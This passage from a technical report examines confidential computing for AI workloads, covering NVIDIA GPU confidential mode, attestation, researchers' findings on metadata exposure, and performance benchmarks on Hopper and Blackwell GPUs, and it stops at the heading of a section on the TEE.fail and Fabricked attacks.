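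AWS makes a broader claim about AI hardware. Wilson says Nitro enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design". That claim rests on Nitro having no administrator login and on the separate cards, not on a proof. In 2024, AWS was already promoting Nitro as a way to protect model weights (AWSInsider, 2024).

### What a proof for GPUs would require

Extending the proof would be easier if each virtual machine had whole GPUs to itself. As with Kata Containers, a flaw in the driver would then endanger only the customer using that virtual machine. AWS could model the GPU as a device that might attempt any memory access, and prove that the engine always configures the IOMMU to block access to other customers' memory. This would require an accurate model of the IOMMU and a proof of the PCI code, but not a proof of NVIDIA's driver.

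AWS would also have to prove the correctness of the code that clears a card's memory between customers and of the software that partitions the NVLink switches, or state as an assumption that both are correct.

If customers share a GPU, the driver and firmware enforce the isolation themselves. Proving that isolation would require their source code, a precise model of the GPU's page tables and memory, a definition of what each tenant can observe, and the right assumptions. An attempt to prove NVIDIA's driver memory-safe for GPU messages of any length would have exposed the missing length check that GPUBreach exploited. If the proof had instead assumed that the GPU sends only valid messages, as NVIDIA's developers did, it could have succeeded and the attack would still have worked.

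NVIDIA also releases new drivers frequently, and each change to the proved code would require revising the proof. It might be more practical to do what AWS did with its hypervisor and move the page tables and the checks on them into a small component that rarely changes. NVIDIA keeps some of the relevant software closed, so it would have to do much of that work itself or give others access.

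## How NVIDIA's confidential computing protects a GPU workload

AWS's proof gives the hospital a reason to trust the code that isolates virtual machines, but it doesn't cover the GPU. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing does, and it is designed to keep prompts and model weights secret from the operator's software, even if that software is hostile. But there is less evidence that it works, because it has no comparable proof and NVIDIA keeps so much of the design secret that outside researchers have had to reconstruct it.

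Academics were the first to propose confidential computing for GPUs. Gu and colleagues point to Graviton, a 2018 proposal to change the GPU's command processor. Its developers could test it only by emulation, because they couldn't modify NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA later released the first commercial GPUs with confidential computing, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

### An operator who controls the whole host

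Suppose the hospital rents a single H100 from an operator it doesn't trust. Under the threat model, the operator controls the boot firmware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the other devices in the machine. The operator can record or alter traffic on the PCIe link, log in through the management controller, put different firmware on the GPU, reassign the GPU to another customer's virtual machine or remove it from its slot. None of this should reveal the hospital's data or let the operator change it unnoticed.

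The threat model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which would probably destroy the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as recording everything on the PCIe link with a bus analyser, a common piece of test equipment connected between the host and the GPU. The paper also mentions taps on the CPU's memory, but the CPU's maker has to provide protection against those. A later section describes how researchers used such a tap to extract attestation keys.

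An H100 can provide this protection only as part of a confidential VM on an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. These technologies protect a virtual machine from its host. The GPU driver runs inside the VM, and the hospital's data passes through the VM on its way to and from the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the VM gets the GPU's data too. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications on flaws in AMD's technology and four on flaws in Intel's, and stress that the fixes require prompt firmware and microcode updates. The operator installs those updates, so the hospital has to check the version numbers in the CPU's attestation report.

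Each confidential VM also gets a whole GPU. The security company CENSUS evaluated confidential GPUs in a cloud and found that MIG partitions were unavailable in confidential mode. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also list MPS as unsupported (NVIDIA, 2025). The law firm therefore can't run a program on the hospital's GPU, which is how an attack like GPUBreach would start.

### Starting an H100 in confidential mode

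The GPU divides its memory into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. Before any customer's data enters the protected region, several small processors on the chip have to start in a trustworthy state.

| Component | Job in confidential mode |
| --- | --- |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks and starts the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the driver |
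| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Move bulk data, encrypting it on the way out and decrypting it on the way in |

The operator first sets a flag in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and this flag turns on confidential mode at the next reset. The GPU then performs a secure boot, in which each stage checks the signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. The FSP starts first, after code fixed in the GPU chip has checked the FSP's firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks that firmware.

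The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which puts it in ordinary system memory, where the operator could alter it. The driver sends the firmware's address and signature to the FSP. The FSP copies the first part of the firmware into the GPU and runs it only if the signature is NVIDIA's. That part then loads and checks the second. An altered copy would fail these checks, so the firmware can safely pass through system memory.

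Gu and colleagues reconstructed this sequence from the open-source parts of the driver, patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer and messages they intercepted. They couldn't see how the GSP hands over to SEC2, because that happens inside the chip. NVIDIA's accounts also conflict about which processor performs attestation. It is the FSP in a 2023 talk but SEC2 in the patents. The researchers consider this discrepancy unimportant for security because the customer has to trust both processors anyway.

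### Agreeing on keys over a hostile link

The driver and the GPU now need to agree on a shared secret, even though the operator can read every message between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the driver and GPU do this through a Diffie-Hellman key exchange within SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions.

An example with small numbers shows the principle. Both sides publicly agree on 5 and 23. The driver secretly picks 6, calculates 5<sup>6</sup>, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The GPU secretly picks 15 and does the same with 5<sup>15</sup>, which gives 19. The driver then raises the GPU's 19 to the power of 6, and the GPU raises the driver's 8 to the power of 15. When they divide their results by 23, both get a remainder of 2. The operator has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 but neither secret exponent.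 Anyone could find exponents this small by trial and error, but at the sizes used in practice, no known method on an ordinary computer can find them in a feasible time.

The exchange creates a secret that only its two participants share, but attestation is needed to show that one of them is a real NVIDIA GPU.

The driver and GPU derive all the keys for the session from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100. Six protect messages and data exchanged with the GSP, and another six protect traffic to SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines. Each engine has separate keys for the driver's own work and the customer's programs, and for each direction within those.

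### Closing the operator's window into the GPU

On an ordinary host, administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings, through a 16 MB window on the PCIe link. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks most of this window and the host's access to the protected memory. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables JTAG, a standard debugging connection, and the management controller can read only basic information about the card's health.

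Some registers have to stay open so the operator can manage the card. To find out how many, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time (about 4.2 million reads), first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
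| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall clearly works, since the number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The remaining exposure is harder to judge because NVIDIA doesn't document most of those 1,042 fields, and one sensitive register could matter more than a thousand harmless ones. A zero is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the firewall is hiding a register or that the register doesn't exist. The scan only read the fields, so it didn't test which ones an operator could change. The researchers have asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why they need to stay open.

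### Checking that the GPU is genuine

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into each GPU. Each time it starts, the GPU combines this key with measurements (hashes) of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different attestation key. The GPU then signs a certificate for the attestation key with the device identity key.

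A program called a verifier checks the GPU for the hospital and can run inside the confidential VM. It first checks a chain of five certificates, which connects the attestation key to the GPU's identity, then to a certificate for the GPU model, and then to NVIDIA's root certificate. Three of the five come from the driver. An attacker who had tampered with the driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

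Next, the verifier sends the GPU a random number. The GPU includes this number in its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). An operator can't answer with an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.

The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some part of the GPU's firmware or configuration, and the versions of the driver and the card's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions, checks their signatures and compares them with the hashes in the report. If even one doesn't match, the GPU isn't in the expected state. If they all match, the customer marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts accepting work.

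A customer who skips these checks may be exposed without noticing. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption on but re-enables the GPU's performance counters, which can reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA's release notes list a known issue in which a GPU started in developer mode is already marked as ready. An operator could start the hospital's GPU this way, and the hospital's programs would run normally, although attestation would fail if the hospital performed it.

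The hospital also has to attest the CPU, because a verifier inside a fake confidential VM could report anything. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* therefore recommends that an external service check the evidence before a key broker releases the keys for the model and data.

Even a successful check depends on NVIDIA, which signs the firmware, issues the certificates, decides which to revoke and publishes the reference measurements. CENSUS found that the main attestation steps worked as expected, but that outsiders can't independently verify the firmware at the root of the chain of trust.

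### Administrators who can open a door from inside

Attestation shows which machine and software started, but not who can log in afterwards. Many customers run their workloads through Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally use "kubectl exec" to open a session inside a container. If the container is in a confidential VM, the administrator gains root access within the encrypted region, even though memory encryption is working correctly and both the CPU and the GPU pass attestation.

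If the operator also runs Kubernetes, this command undoes the protection the hospital is paying for. Schambach and colleagues propose releasing keys to one application instead of the whole VM. Their system, EnclaveX, adds a module to the VM's kernel that hashes the running application and sends the hash to a key service in its own trusted execution environment. The service checks the CPU and GPU, then the application, before releasing the keys. EnclaveX also disables the kernel features that would let an administrator dump the application's memory.

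The hospital must therefore also trust the kernel module and its settings. EnclaveX is built on SCONE, a product of Scontain, where two of the researchers work. Their tests measured speed, so they provide little evidence of how well the design would withstand an attack by a determined administrator.

NVIDIA's own container design also uses virtual machines. It combines GPU confidential computing with Kata Containers, and the first general release supports H100 and H200 cards (NVIDIA's *Release Notes*). The VM downloads and unpacks the container image itself, so the host never handles the decrypted files.

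### Following one prompt to the GPU and back

A doctor's question reaches the hospital's confidential VM over an encrypted network connection, and software in the VM decrypts it. The CPU blocks all devices from reading the VM's private memory, so the GPU can't fetch the question directly. Instead, the VM and the GPU exchange data through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in memory that the VM has marked as shared. The operator can read everything in this buffer.

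As Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, the transfer has five steps:

1. Software in the VM encrypts the question in private memory.
2. It copies the encrypted question into the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it over the PCIe link.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region of GPU memory.
5. When the answer is ready, a copy engine encrypts it and puts it in the staging buffer, and the VM decrypts it.

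The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It uses the key and a number called an initialization vector (IV) to generate a stream of random-looking bits. It then combines the stream with the data using XOR, which writes 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the data is 0110 and the stream is 1010, the encrypted result is 1100. The receiver generates the same stream and applies XOR again to recover 0110.

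The sender must never use the same stream twice. Suppose it also encrypts 0011 with the stream 1010, which gives 1001. An operator who combines the two encrypted messages with XOR gets 0101, the same result as combining the two original messages, because the stream cancels out. If the operator can guess one message, they can compute the other. The GPU and driver avoid this by increasing the IV after every message.

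The changing IV also stops the operator from resending an old message. AES-GCM attaches a tag to each message, and the receiver recalculates the tag using the key and its own count of messages so far. If the operator records message 41 and sends it again as message 42, the tags don't match and the receiver rejects it.

An IV has 96 bits, so using every possible value would take more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second. Yet NVIDIA warns that an application can run out of IVs and crash, which suggests that only some of the 96 bits serve as a counter. Replacing the key in time prevents this, but as of August 2025, Hopper's eight-GPU mode and the newer Blackwell cards didn't support key replacement. A customer using the eight-GPU mode had to restart the whole VM to get new keys.

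The question, the weights and the KV cache are unencrypted inside the protected region, and the firewall prevents the operator from reaching them. The GPU also prevents its own programs from leaking the data. Once a compute unit has touched protected memory, any attempt by that unit to use memory outside the region causes a fault. Copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first.

The H100's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the connection between them. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses external memory chips, whose connections are easier to tap, and NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to them. When the hospital finishes with a GPU, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

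Many existing programs probably run unchanged, as NVIDIA says they should, but some let the GPU read ordinary CPU memory directly, which the staging buffer prevents. The August 2025 release notes list 11 of NVIDIA's own sample programs that are expected to fail. They also list as unsupported the feature that lets a GPU and a network card exchange data without going through the CPU's memory. Large models spread over several servers often use this feature.

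### What outsiders found on six data paths

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University identified six paths by which data moves between the confidential VM and the GPU, including the one a prompt takes, and examined what a hostile host could learn or change on each. They used a server with AMD processors and assigned one of its H100s to a confidential VM. They modified the open-source parts of the driver to record its activity, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as an attacker would.

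| Data path | Protection they observed | What the host can still see or change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands from the driver to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths |
| Driver's memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted | Rough size, from timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted | A counter that shows when a fault occurs |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | Signed set-up commands, then encrypted commands | Queue and completion signals of the set-up channel |
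| Wiping of freed memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves and their completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Calls to encryption functions | Unknown |

The first path carries commands, such as requests to allocate memory. The researchers identified 1,588 types. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the information around them readable. To find this information, an attacker has to locate one table in what could be many gigabytes of VM memory. The table's first entry is the table's own address, so an attacker can find it by checking whether each 4,096-byte page starts with its own address.

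The host can use the table to find the queues of commands waiting for the GSP. The length of a long command is often enough to identify its type with high accuracy. The host can also change the numbers that mark which command comes next, which might let it repeat, reorder or skip commands. The researchers raise this as a possibility but don't describe doing it. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well.

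Transfer times give an observer only limited information. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one VM. Those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of each request dominated, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones. However, the recorded transfers were the driver's own management transfers, and a customer's prompts normally travel through the copy engines.

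Some of the other gaps exist because SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but can't encrypt. When it finishes wiping a block of memory, it therefore sends the driver an unprotected signal. The host can't forge the wipe command, because the driver signs it. But the host could change the completion signal, and the driver might then reuse the memory before it has been wiped. Gu and colleagues don't know why NVIDIA built SEC2 without encryption.

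The CUDA path matters most to the hospital because it carries prompts, model weights and the customer's GPU programs. NVIDIA doesn't publish the code for this path, so the researchers could say less about it than about the others. They saw CUDA's driver fetch the right kinds of keys and call encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's statement that it encrypts everything entering or leaving the GPU. They couldn't confirm that the driver encrypts every item that needs protection, and they call their account of this path speculation.

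None of the findings exposed a prompt or a model's weights. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They attribute the gaps to the age of the software, much of which NVIDIA wrote for hosts it could trust and has had to adapt one path at a time. They tested only H100s, with driver versions 550 and 570, so later versions may have closed some of these gaps or opened others. They reported all the findings to NVIDIA's security staff, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a response.

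### From one GPU to a whole rack

At first, a confidential VM could have only one H100, which is too little for a large model. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe, a mode for Hopper servers that assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVLink switches to one confidential VM. NVIDIA says the attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. An attacker who tapped an NVLink connection between GPUs could therefore read the model's intermediate results. The mode also requires one VM to take all eight GPUs, so two customers can't have four each. They could still share the server with one GPU each, because the August 2025 release let an operator run several single-GPU confidential VMs on the same machine.

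The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption hardware built into NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode that gives up to eight GPUs to one confidential VM and encrypts the links between them. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month as their white paper still limited each VM to one Blackwell GPU and called the limit temporary. In a later post in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user reports eight B200 GPUs working with encrypted NVLink under driver version 590. The report doesn't include a test of the system's security.

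NVIDIA announced the generation after that, Rubin, in January 2026, with systems due from partners in the second half of the year (CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026)). VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every bus, including NVLink. NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one security domain, which would be large enough for models that don't fit on any single server.

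Rubin also changes whom the customer has to trust. NVIDIA now makes the rack's CPUs as well as its GPUs, so a flaw in the company's processes could affect both. NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", in which an AI developer runs all the software on a dedicated machine and doesn't have to trust the infrastructure provider. NVIDIA claims on its page that this setup protects models, but doesn't give enough detail for a reader to check.

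### Giving the GPU direct access to private memory

The staging buffer slows transfers because software has to encrypt and copy everything that passes through it. Gu and colleagues add that the buffer makes mistakes more likely, since developers have to decide whether each kind of data needs protection. Trusted I/O would remove the staging buffer by letting the confidential VM give the GPU access to its private memory.

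Three standards work together. SPDM lets the CPU's side authenticate the device and agree on keys with it. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential VM.

When the operator assigns a GPU to the hospital's VM, a trusted component on the CPU side contacts a matching component in the GPU. The CPU-side component checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the IOMMU lets the GPU read and write the VM's private memory and continues to block other devices. In Intel's version, TDX Connect, each PCIe packet also carries a bit that marks it as trusted. AMD's version, SEV-TIO, keeps a table of each device's security status in the IOMMU.

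Direct access could close several of the gaps on the six data paths, because command queues and completion signals would no longer have to be in shared memory. But the VM would have to trust the GPU more, because a GPU with compromised firmware could read or change any private memory that the VM had opened to it. With a staging buffer, such a GPU can reach only the data sent to it and the shared pages. GPUBreach has already shown how an attacker can take control of the host through a driver that trusts its GPU too much.

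Trusted I/O needs support from the CPU, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them, and the operating system. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and later releases are due to add more. NVIDIA's white paper says Blackwell can use direct access with suitable software, but Gu and colleagues found that the notes for driver version 590 still listed only staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell.

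### Accelerators from other companies

These standards aren't specific to NVIDIA, so other companies' chips could use them to join a confidential VM. AMD already makes CPUs that can run confidential VMs, but that doesn't give its AI accelerators a protected mode like the H100's. Researchers have also built confidential computing into other AI chips, including Graphcore's. Gu and colleagues say these researchers generally had more freedom to change the hardware than they would have had with an NVIDIA GPU.

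Not all AI chips support confidential computing. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet offer it. This matters to large developers because many use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs. If a developer copies the same weights to all three, a thief only has to defeat the protection on the least secure one.

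## What GPU confidential computing costs in speed

Encryption and the staging buffer take time, so each of the hospital's GPUs answers fewer questions per second when protection is on. Published measurements of the loss range from almost nothing to more than half. Researchers agree that arithmetic inside the GPU runs at nearly full speed and that the delay comes from moving commands and data in and out.

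### Paired runs on eight Blackwell GPUs

The most detailed study is *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). It comes from Confidential.ai, a company that may have a commercial interest in showing that protection slows workloads very little. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks, model and GPUs both times. In one run, the GPUs were in confidential mode and Intel TDX protected the virtual machine. In the other, both protections were off.

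With confidential computing on and well-configured software, a model with 229 billion parameters produced about 1.5% fewer tokens per second on four GPUs and about 3% fewer on eight. With poorly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer in the configurations the researchers recommend.

The 3% figure is for prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With 256-token answers, the same model on eight GPUs lost 14% of its speed. A hospital that mostly asks for short summaries can expect a loss closer to 14%.

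### A fixed charge for each command

Producing one token can take hundreds of commands from the CPU to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured the time to send one command, using a small test program without any serving software. It took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. They attribute the extra 12 microseconds to the encrypted channel between the driver and the GPU's management processor.

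They then had the program imitate one decode step for a batch of eight requests. The imitated step has 181 commands, made up of five matrix multiplications for each of 36 layers and a final operation that scores the possible next tokens.

| How the CPU sends the commands | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 2.644 ms | 6.358 ms | 2.41 times |
| As one CUDA graph | 2.500 ms | 2.589 ms | 1.04 times |

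If the 181 commands are sent one at a time and each takes an extra 12.25 microseconds, the step should take about 2.2 milliseconds longer, but it took 3.7 milliseconds longer. The paper doesn't explain the other 1.5 milliseconds. It describes 12 microseconds as a minimum and reports about 31 microseconds per command when all eight GPUs work as a group, but this test used one GPU. The measured increase is about 20 microseconds per command, close to the 19 that Verma and Drean (2026) found on a B300, a newer Blackwell card, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

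A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of commands that the CPU can start with a single command. Capturing the whole step in one graph removed nearly all the extra time, so the unexplained 1.5 milliseconds probably also comes from sending commands separately.

Real serving software rarely captures a whole step in one graph. According to Asad and Grunseid, vLLM breaks its graph at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step. In their test of a nine-billion-parameter model, vLLM's throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second, adding 2.28 milliseconds to each step. They treat this as confirmation of their model of the slowdown, since 185 commands at 12 microseconds each take 2.22 milliseconds. But elsewhere in the paper they cite the same slowdown as an example of a different problem, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

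### Waiting for each token

The other problem arises at the end of a step, when the CPU needs the token the GPU generated. Normally the GPU copies the token back in the background while the serving software prepares the next step. With protection on, the copy goes through the staging buffer and the software has to wait for it, so the GPU sits idle between steps.

An eight-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on a version of SGLang without a fix for this. With 64 requests at once, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. The fix moves the wait to a separate worker thread so the main program can continue. With the fix and CUDA graphs, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU ran within 1% of its unprotected speed in the main test. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

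Some low estimates of the slowdown depend on which servers are compared. The company Phala raised a model's throughput on a protected B300 server from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second by turning off the feature that prepares steps in advance. It puts the remaining slowdown at about 1%, but only against an unprotected server that also has the feature off. Phala says the change closed 57% of the gap, which implies that an unprotected server with the feature on reaches about 4,520 tokens a second and that the protected server was still 9% slower.

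### The charge for traffic between GPUs

Blackwell GPUs that share a model encrypt the partial results they exchange for every token. Asad and Grunseid describe the overhead as constant per byte. In direct transfers, bandwidth fell by 11 to 18%, depending on how the GPUs moved the data. For two common group exchanges, they report a 10% loss, but their measurements (185 to 156 GB/s, and 149 to 130 GB/s) give losses of 16% and 13%.

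The per-byte overhead explains why the slowdown is larger for short answers. In the prefill stage, the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt at once and have to wait for the links. In the decode stage, they exchange results for only one new token per request at each step. A long answer spreads the prefill delay over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the speed loss because each exchange involved fewer GPUs. The protected service still ran at 94% of its eight-GPU speed.

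Verma and Drean found a delay that the per-byte account doesn't explain. They work at Tinfoil, which sells private AI services and so has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. On their Blackwell server, large transfers kept 89% of their bandwidth, but every small exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer, whatever its size. The delay was nearly the same on their Hopper server, at 9 to 13 microseconds, although Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink. They suspect NVIDIA's closed firmware is the cause but can't confirm it.

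Asad and Grunseid's own data contain the same delay. A small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with protection and 3.7 without, so it makes sense to add a third term to their model for the delay in each exchange between GPUs. Faster link encryption wouldn't reduce this delay, but software that combines several small exchanges into one would.

### Hopper measurements, 2024 and 2026

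In an early study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues, some of them at Phala, measured speed losses of up to 7% on an H100 and 9% on an H200. A 70-billion-parameter model on the H100 had no measurable loss.

That last result is largely due to the model's slow speed of about 2.5 tokens a second, or one every 400 milliseconds. In the same tests, protection added about 0.56 milliseconds per token to an eight-billion-parameter model, and a delay of that size would be negligible in a 400-millisecond step. As GPUs and serving software get faster, the same fixed delay takes up a larger share of each step.

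Later tests of single Hopper cards found larger slowdowns. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an H100 rented from Google Cloud for Anonym, a part of Mozilla. In their tests, protection cut throughput by 15% for a seven-billion-parameter model and 17% for one with 30 billion. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected speed. The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%.

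The larger model did worse here, the opposite of the 2024 result. A likely reason is that it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token. The GPU does less arithmetic per token than it does for the smaller model, so fixed overheads take a larger share of the time. Wang and colleagues didn't profile the machine, so they couldn't test this or any other explanation.

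They also found that protection lowers the load at which a service starts to fall behind. With 32 requests in progress on the 30-billion-parameter model, the protected server had reached its limit, and the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds. The unprotected server still had room for more requests, so its typical wait was 2.9 seconds. The researchers call this point an anomaly rather than a typical slowdown, but a hospital whose traffic peaks every morning might reach it daily.

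### Why the figures disagree

The table gives each loss as a share of unprotected speed where the source allows it. Park and Thans (2026) tested AMD and Intel servers in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, though its results range from 92.5% to 99%.

| Test | GPUs | Serving software | Throughput lost |
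| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | vLLM, 2024 | 0 to 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Not named | 10 to 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | TensorRT-LLM, early 2025 | About 26 to 39% |
| Park and Thans | NVIDIA, model not named | vLLM | 1 to 13% |
| Park and Thans | NVIDIA, model not named | SGLang | 3 to 66% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang without the fix | 34 to 39% |
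| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | SGLang with the fix | 0 to 14% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | SGLang with the fix | 1 to 7.5% |

The slowdown depends more on the software version than on which engine is used. SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine, each appear near both ends of the range. Verma and Drean measured delays between tokens only about 1% longer with a 2026 version of TensorRT-LLM that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode. With ordinary vLLM, they found delays about 30% longer on a busy server and more than twice as long on a quiet one.

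Much of the remaining variation in speed loss comes from load. A larger batch gives the GPU more arithmetic per command, so the fixed overhead takes up a smaller share of each step. In tests by Schambach and colleagues, the loss fell from about 39% with one request to 26% with 64. When GPUs share a model, heavier load also increases the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid measured no loss with up to eight simultaneous requests and 5.4% with 64 or more. Under very heavy load, requests queue, and Park and Thans found that the delay users experience often grew by twice as much as expected from the throughput figures.

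### Training takes a larger share

In Asad and Grunseid's training tests, confidential computing lengthened each step for a 41-billion-parameter model from 13.95 seconds to 15.8. At that rate, a 30-day training run would take 34 days. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size slowed by 11%. In a third test, which they leave out of their summary, training the first model with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer. They recommend 16-bit numbers for protected training.

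Verma and Drean report larger losses for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Throughput fell by 18 to 21% when updating all the weights, and by 30 to 32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA lost more because it does less arithmetic but still needs many of the same commands. Verma and Drean ran each test only once per mode.

The two teams also disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole loss in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But the 18% loss occurred on a Hopper server, where that traffic isn't encrypted, so at least some of that loss must have another cause.

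None of these studies measured training across several servers, which is how developers train the largest models. Without direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, the data has to pass through the staging buffer, at about 10 GB/s per GPU. If two servers each trained a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model and exchanged updates after every step, each GPU would have to send about 10 GB and receive about 10 GB, at two bytes per number. That would add roughly two seconds to a 15.8-second step, unless the software could overlap the transfer with computation. This is a rough estimate, and a run with thousands of GPUs could behave very differently.

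NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" across the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack in *Confidential AI Solutions*. Paired tests like those on the B200 would show whether this is true. The speed of a training run larger than one rack would still depend on the network between racks.

### What else a customer gives up

Developers lose some of the tools for finding out why a protected model is slow. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of GPU programs and restricts fine-grained timers to limit side channels. One standard timing function can return negative durations. Some serving software uses such timings to choose the fastest version of a GPU program, so it may pick a slower one until its developers switch to another clock.

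Confidential mode also blocks NVSwitch multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and the switch copies it to several other GPUs. Programs that rely on multicast must use a slower method or be rewritten.

Loading a model takes longer too. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, transfers to the GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 GB/s, so 70 GB of weights would take 20 seconds to load instead of 1.4. The slower transfers hardly affect a model that stays on the GPU all day, but Park and Thans measured an overhead of more than 150% when part of a model was kept in CPU memory. Attestation took only about 1.2 seconds in Schambach and colleagues' tests, and a server normally does it once, at start-up. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power draw, and the GPU reserved just 0.7 GB of its 183 GB of memory.

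### When cost is a good reason to leave protection off

A service that needs 100 GPUs without protection needs 104 if protection slows them by 3%, and 154 if it slows them by 35%. For a hospital that sends medical records to someone else's server, needing four extra GPUs is a weak reason to forgo encryption. Needing 54 extra is a serious concern, but mostly a reason to update the software. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity on a single H100 and then testing with real traffic, which is sensible for anyone who can't confirm that their engine has the fixes.

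Without MIG partitions, small customers have to pay for a whole GPU however little of it they use. This cost is bigger for them than the slowdown, and none of these percentages include it.

For training, the decision depends more on who runs the machines. A developer that trains on its own servers would pay 10 to 30% more mainly to protect the model from its own administrators, so it might reasonably spend the money on other defences instead. A developer that rents thousands of GPUs from a company it doesn't trust has a much stronger reason to want protection, but there is no published figure for the cost.

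## Breaking the hardware's promise: TEE.fail and Fabricked

The hospital accepts slower answers so that it doesn't have to trust the operator. Its protection depends on the CPU as well as the GPU, because a protected GPU works only with a confidential VM. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, which extracts secrets from confidential VMs by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory. In April 2026, a group at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, which breaks into confidential VMs on AMD servers using software alone.

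Neither attack defeats the GPU's own defences, and neither has to, because the hospital's prompts pass through the VM's memory.

### How repeated data gives a secret away

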